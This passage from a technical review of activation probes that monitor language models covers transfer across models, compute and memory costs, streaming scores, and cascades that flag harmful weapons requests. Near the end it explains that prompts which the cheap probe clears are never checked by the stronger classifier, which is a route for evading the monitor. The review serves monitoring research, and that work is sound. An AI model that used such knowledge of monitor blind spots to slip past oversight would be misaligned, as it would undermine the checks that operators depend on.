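| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

The aligned classifier scores 0.018 to 0.060 lower than one trained on labelled answers from the new model. An operator without those labels would otherwise have to use a method that needs none, such as measuring how much several sampled answers agree. The aligned classifier scores 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the best of six such methods.

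Sharma and colleagues also calculated AUROC using only pairs of answers to the same question, so a classifier gets no credit for recognising hard questions. By this measure, the transferred classifiers score 0.78 to 0.85, 0.02 to 0.04 below those trained on the new model. The transferred classifiers therefore keep some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trivia tests of relative representations don't establish that this ability transfers.

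The experiment used only two models of similar size and two datasets. It also kept the dataset the same when it changed the model, so the old classifier had already learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question. The classifier could perform much worse if an operator introduces a new model and a new task together.

### Comparing the three methods

The table shows how much of the AUROC above 0.5 each method keeps, compared with the same type of classifier trained on labelled data from the new model.

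| Method | Data from the new model | What has to be trained | AUROC above chance kept | Parameters of new models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-ViT with a new adapter | Labelled answers | Adapter with about 0.5 million weights | 101% on average | 7 to 8 billion |
| LOTUS with alignment | Unlabelled responses, which the old model also reads | Linear map with about 0.8 million weights | 84% to 95% | 7 to 8 billion |
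| Relative representations | 300 or 600 unlabelled prompts | Nothing | 59% to 100% in the main tests, none in the worst cases | 1 to 70 billion |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show whether LOTUS transfers better than relative representations. LOTUS fits its map on responses from the new model, which may let it correct differences that angles can't. But relative representations have been tested on more models and tasks, in much harder tests, and LOTUS might fail some of those too. Apart from one experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, every new model in these studies has at most 20 billion parameters.

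The unlabelled methods give no dependable warning when they fail. Bakker and Louizos found that a model's accuracy on the task predicts how well a probe will transfer, but measuring accuracy requires labels. They also tested a text's distance to its nearest anchor, which was only moderately related to the loss of accuracy.

An operator would therefore still need some labelled examples from the new model, but checking a probe takes far fewer than training one. With 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish a probe that works from one that scores 0.52, as on GPT-OSS.

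## What does it cost to run on live traffic?

A classifier that reads every layer and token can add well under 1% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. Holding the hidden states in memory is a bigger problem, as is the delay if the classifier can't give a score until the response is finished. Operators can also combine a probe that needs little compute with a classifier that needs more but checks only the unclear cases.

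### Computation

A language model uses each of its weights about once per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. A linear probe on one layer with 4,096 features needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, about two million times fewer. The table gives approximate totals for a 100-token response from a model with 32 layers.

| Classifier | Multiplications | Share of the 8-billion-parameter model's own |
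|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer, every token | 410,000 | 0.00005% |
| Attention pooling, one layer | 820,000 | 0.0001% |
| Linear probe, all layers, every token | 13 million | 0.002% |
| CLAP, last token only | 40 million | 0.005% |
| ACT-ViT, 100 patches | 500 million | 0.06% |
| ACT-ViT, 800 patches | 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| Separate text classifier with 8 billion parameters | 800 billion | 100% |

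ACT-ViT needs over a thousand times as many multiplications as a pooled linear probe, but both are tiny next to the model they monitor.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter text classifier takes about a million times as much computation as their attention probe. They count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for the language model but apparently as one for the probe, so the ratio is closer to half a million. The gap widens on long texts, because a language model's attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. By their formula, these comparisons add about 7% to the text classifier's computation at 4,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, they would take about 15 times as much computation as everything else in the model, while the probe's computation per token would stay the same.

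### Memory and data transfer

A model normally discards a layer's hidden states soon after the next layer has used them. A linear probe can score each one as it appears, so it never holds more than about 8 kilobytes. A classifier that reads across all layers and tokens has to keep all of their hidden states. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give the example of a model with 50 layers and 4,096 features that writes 512 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the activation tensor takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, and a batch of 64 takes up about 13 gigabytes. Pooling each tensor to 8 × 100 × 4,096 makes it 32 times smaller, or 6.6 megabytes.

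Long prompts are much harder to handle. The full tensor for a 900,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model would take 236 gigabytes, about three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 graphics processor.

An operator could avoid storing most of this. ACT-ViT keeps only the maximum over each group of four layers, and the operator can update that maximum as each layer finishes. ACT-ViT's adapter could then immediately reduce the result to 128 numbers, leaving 0.2 megabytes to store for a 100-token response. This doesn't work for longer responses, because ACT-ViT pools their tokens into blocks before the adapter, and the size of each block depends on the response's final length.

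If the classifier runs on a different device from the model, the operator also has to move the data. Over a connection that carries 25 gigabytes per second, the 0.2-gigabyte tensor would take about 8 milliseconds and the pooled tensor about 0.3 milliseconds. A probe that runs on the same device as the model only has to send its score.

For training, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving hidden states to disk so that researchers can try new probe designs without rerunning the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends recomputing them during training instead. Kramár and colleagues think the advice differs because their probes read one layer, while storage for a multi-layer probe grows with the number of layers. Storage for one layer can be cheap. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

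### ACT-ViT's run-time

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that ACT-ViT takes about 10⁻⁵ seconds per response. They don't state whether this includes recording the hidden states or pooling them, or whether it is an average over a batch.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ seconds appears to be a batch average that leaves out the pooling. Even the version with 100 patches would have to perform 50 trillion multiplications per second to finish in that time, and a graphics processor comes close to such rates only when it handles many responses together. Pooling a 100-token response from a 32-layer model also requires first reading 26 megabytes. Reading that much in 10⁻⁵ seconds would take 2.6 terabytes per second, more than the memory of the Nvidia L-40 used for the measurement can deliver.

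ACT-ViT's running time hardly matters in practice. A monitored model that writes 50 tokens per second takes two seconds to write a 100-token response. ACT-ViT would add only 10 milliseconds to that, even if it took a thousand times longer than reported.

Training is also quick. Training jointly on all 15 datasets took less than three hours, and training on each one separately took 3 hours and 40 minutes in total. Searching 24 combinations of settings for each dataset would raise that second total to about 88 hours if every run took equally long.

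Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested smaller grids, using Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Reducing the grid from eight layer groups and 100 token positions to four and 20 made the tensor ten times smaller and cut training time from ten minutes to about one. The AUROC was about 0.86, compared with 0.880 for the larger grid and 0.806 for the best linear probe, so the smaller grid kept almost three quarters of the gain over the probe. However, ACT-ViT's gain is larger here than in any other case, and a similar loss of 0.02 elsewhere would often leave no gain.

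### Which classifiers can score a response as the model writes it?

An operator who wants to stop a harmful response partway through needs a score before the response ends. Otherwise, users either see unchecked text or wait for the whole response, which takes 20 seconds for 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second. Prompts don't have this problem because the whole prompt is available at the start.

Because later tokens don't change the hidden states of earlier ones, a classifier can score text as it appears if it can summarise the earlier tokens in a form that is easy to update. A running mean needs only a total and a count. Attention pooling looks harder, because every new token changes the weights of all the others, but Kramár and colleagues point out that the classifier can update its result without going back over the text. It keeps two sums:

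top(n) = top(n−1) + e^(q·h(ℓ, n)) × (v·h(ℓ, n))

bottom(n) = bottom(n−1) + e^(q·h(ℓ, n))

The pooled score after token n is top(n) / bottom(n). If the first two tokens each have q·h = 0 and v·h = −1, then top(2) is −2 and bottom(2) is 2, so the score is −1. If the third token has q·h = 2 and v·h = 4, then top(3) is 27.6 and bottom(3) is 9.4, and the score rises to 2.9.

| Classifier | What it keeps from earlier tokens | Can it score unfinished text? |
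|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a running mean | A total and a count | Yes |
| Maximum or moving average | One or two numbers | Yes |
| Attention pooling | Two sums per head | Yes |
| Rolling attention | Values for the last 10 tokens | Yes |
| Covariance probe | Sums of 64 features and of their products | Yes |
| Axial probe | Vectors for every earlier token | Yes, at a growing cost per token |
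| LOTUS | Every feature's values, to find the percentiles | Only by recomputing the summary |
| ACT-ViT | The pooled grid | Only by rerunning the transformer |

ACT-ViT has to be rerun because its attention works in both directions, so a new token can change the output for every earlier patch. Rerunning it after every token would add about 0.8% to the monitored model's computation with 100 patches and 12% with 800. Running the 800-patch version once every 20 tokens would add 0.6%.

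A score computed partway through a response may be unreliable, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT only on complete responses, and an unfinished answer may look quite different.

### Training a probe to score unfinished text

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce false alarms in probes that score text as it appears. The paper argues that such probes depend too much on a few high-scoring tokens, so a harmless question that names a pathogen can trigger an alarm.

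Like Anthropic's, their probe is linear, reads all layers and averages its scores over the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄(t) at each token t. Anthropic's training method gives most of the weight to the highest smoothed scores. He and colleagues instead train on the mean of the eight highest. For harmless texts only, they add a penalty:

penalty = Σ p(t) (z̄(t) − μ)² / Σ p(t), where p(t) = σ(z̄(t)/2)

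Here μ is the average of z̄(t) weighted by p(t). The penalty is large when a few scores are much higher than the rest. He and colleagues don't apply it to harmful texts because evidence of a real attack may appear in several separate places.

The eight-score average is described as requiring several pieces of evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The 16-token windows overlap, so one token can appear in 16 of them. If a single token scores 79 and all the others score −1, every window that contains it averages (79 − 15)/16 = 4, so the eight highest-scoring windows can all get their high scores from the same token.

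The method still works slightly better than Anthropic's. The table gives results for chemical weapons requests, measured by log-space AUROC, which puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. Low rates therefore count for much more than in ordinary AUROC.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weighted loss | 0.789 | 0.735 | 0.764 |
| Mean of the eight highest scores | 0.810 | 0.755 | 0.776 |
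| Mean of the eight highest scores, plus the penalty | 0.817 | 0.762 | 0.781 |

The standard deviations are as high as 0.028, so the differences for Llama could be partly chance. On biological weapons requests, He and colleagues report that their method detects 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming baselines at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a relative increase, like going from 50% to 68%.

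The choice of activations affected the probe's performance more than the training method did. On the chemical requests, reading the output of each layer's feed-forward network instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 0.066 to 0.12. Most of the classifiers in the earlier comparisons read the residual stream, so they might also improve from this change.

The probe has 262,000 parameters and scored 0.822 on biological requests, almost matching the 0.824 of a fine-tuned Llama text classifier with 8 billion parameters. On general high-stakes conversations, the text classifier was well ahead, scoring 0.740 to the probe's 0.665. The probe may have less evidence to accumulate in these conversations, because they average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons exchanges.

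Smoothing also delays the alarm. When running the classifier, He and colleagues apply a moving average to the already smoothed scores, giving each new score a weight of 10%. If every token's score jumped from −4 to +4 when the harmful text began, the average would turn positive at the 16th harmful token, after about a dozen words. That delay is small for a long set of instructions, but the alarm could come too late if the harmful part is one short phrase.

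### Sending unclear cases to a costlier classifier

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every text and a costlier one only on some of them. If the probe costs c₁ per text, the language model costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share f of the texts, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

The probe's own cost is close to zero, so nearly all of the total depends on f.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on high-stakes conversations. They ranked the texts by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its scores with the probe's. When they sent 40% of the texts to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cascade did as well as using that model on every text. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model still improved the result even though it was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B,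 but some came close with much less compute.

Sending the texts that score near the median to the language model suits the test data, where half of the texts are high-stakes. If only one text in 10,000 were harmful, the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless message, and the cascade would use most of its language model calls on routine traffic instead of unclear cases. An operator would have to send the texts that score near the decision threshold instead.

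Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Flash. On their weighted error measure, the rolling attention probe alone has an error of 2.64%, and Flash alone has 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe sent 8% of queries to Flash according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another.

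The cascade's accuracy advantage over Flash is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues also picked the lowest-error result using the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new prompts. The cost saving is much larger and doesn't depend on such small differences. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every cost.

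### Reusing the model's own layers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested monitors for prompts that ask about biological weapons. They trained linear probes on an Anthropic model and compared them with separate text classifiers of several sizes. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which leaves the original model unchanged and reuses the computation from its earlier layers.

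The table gives the computation each method is assumed to use, as a share of the monitored model's computation. The figures for the retrained layer and for the probes that add no text are only illustrative, because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

| Monitor | Assumed cost | Comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
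| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between those that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as one that costs 25% |

The added question is whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the probe reads the question's last token. The model has to process the question, so this probe uses more compute and can delay the response. Retraining two, four, eight or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

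A cascade that starts with either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer uses less than a tenth of the strongest classifier's compute, without a significant loss in performance. The formula for a cascade's compute shows why the probe is the better choice on a tight budget. If the whole cascade may use at most 5% of the largest model's compute, the probe leaves 4.9% for the strong classifier, enough to check about one harmless prompt in 20. The retrained layer leaves only 0.75%, enough for about one in 133.

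The main weakness of such a cascade is that the strong classifier never checks prompts the probe has cleared. If an attacker finds wording that reliably gets a low probe score, a better second classifier won't help. The attacks in this test came from people who were targeting other classifiers, so the results don't show how easily someone could find such wording. Attackers have directly targeted Anthropic's later cascade, which adds perhaps 1% to the cost of running the model.

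### Spending more computation within one probe

Truncated polynomial classifiers apply the same idea inside a single probe. Oldfield and colleagues introduced them in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), and McKenzie and colleagues describe them as linear probes with added interactions between features. A version with pairs of features could compute

s = b + w·h + Σ c(i, j) h(i) h(j)

where h(i) is the i-th feature and c(i, j) is a learned weight for each pair. The probe can compute the linear part first and add the products only when the score is close to the threshold. As in the covariance probe, the products capture combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

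With 4,096 features, there are about 8.4 million pairs. Using all of them on every token would take only about 0.1% of the compute an 8-billion-parameter model uses, so skipping them on clear cases saves little. Fitting 8.4 million weights to a few thousand labelled examples is the harder problem, and a practical version needs a more compact way to represent the pairs.

An operator could also run a linear probe first and use ACT-ViT only on the responses the probe leaves unclear, but this would save memory more than computation. If the model's hidden states stay in memory until the probe has decided, the operator must still store the full grid for every response. The operator could instead discard them and rerun the model on only the unclear responses. With 5% of responses unclear, this would add about 5% to the model's computation, far more than ACT-ViT itself adds, but the operator would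 need to store the grid for only one response in 20.
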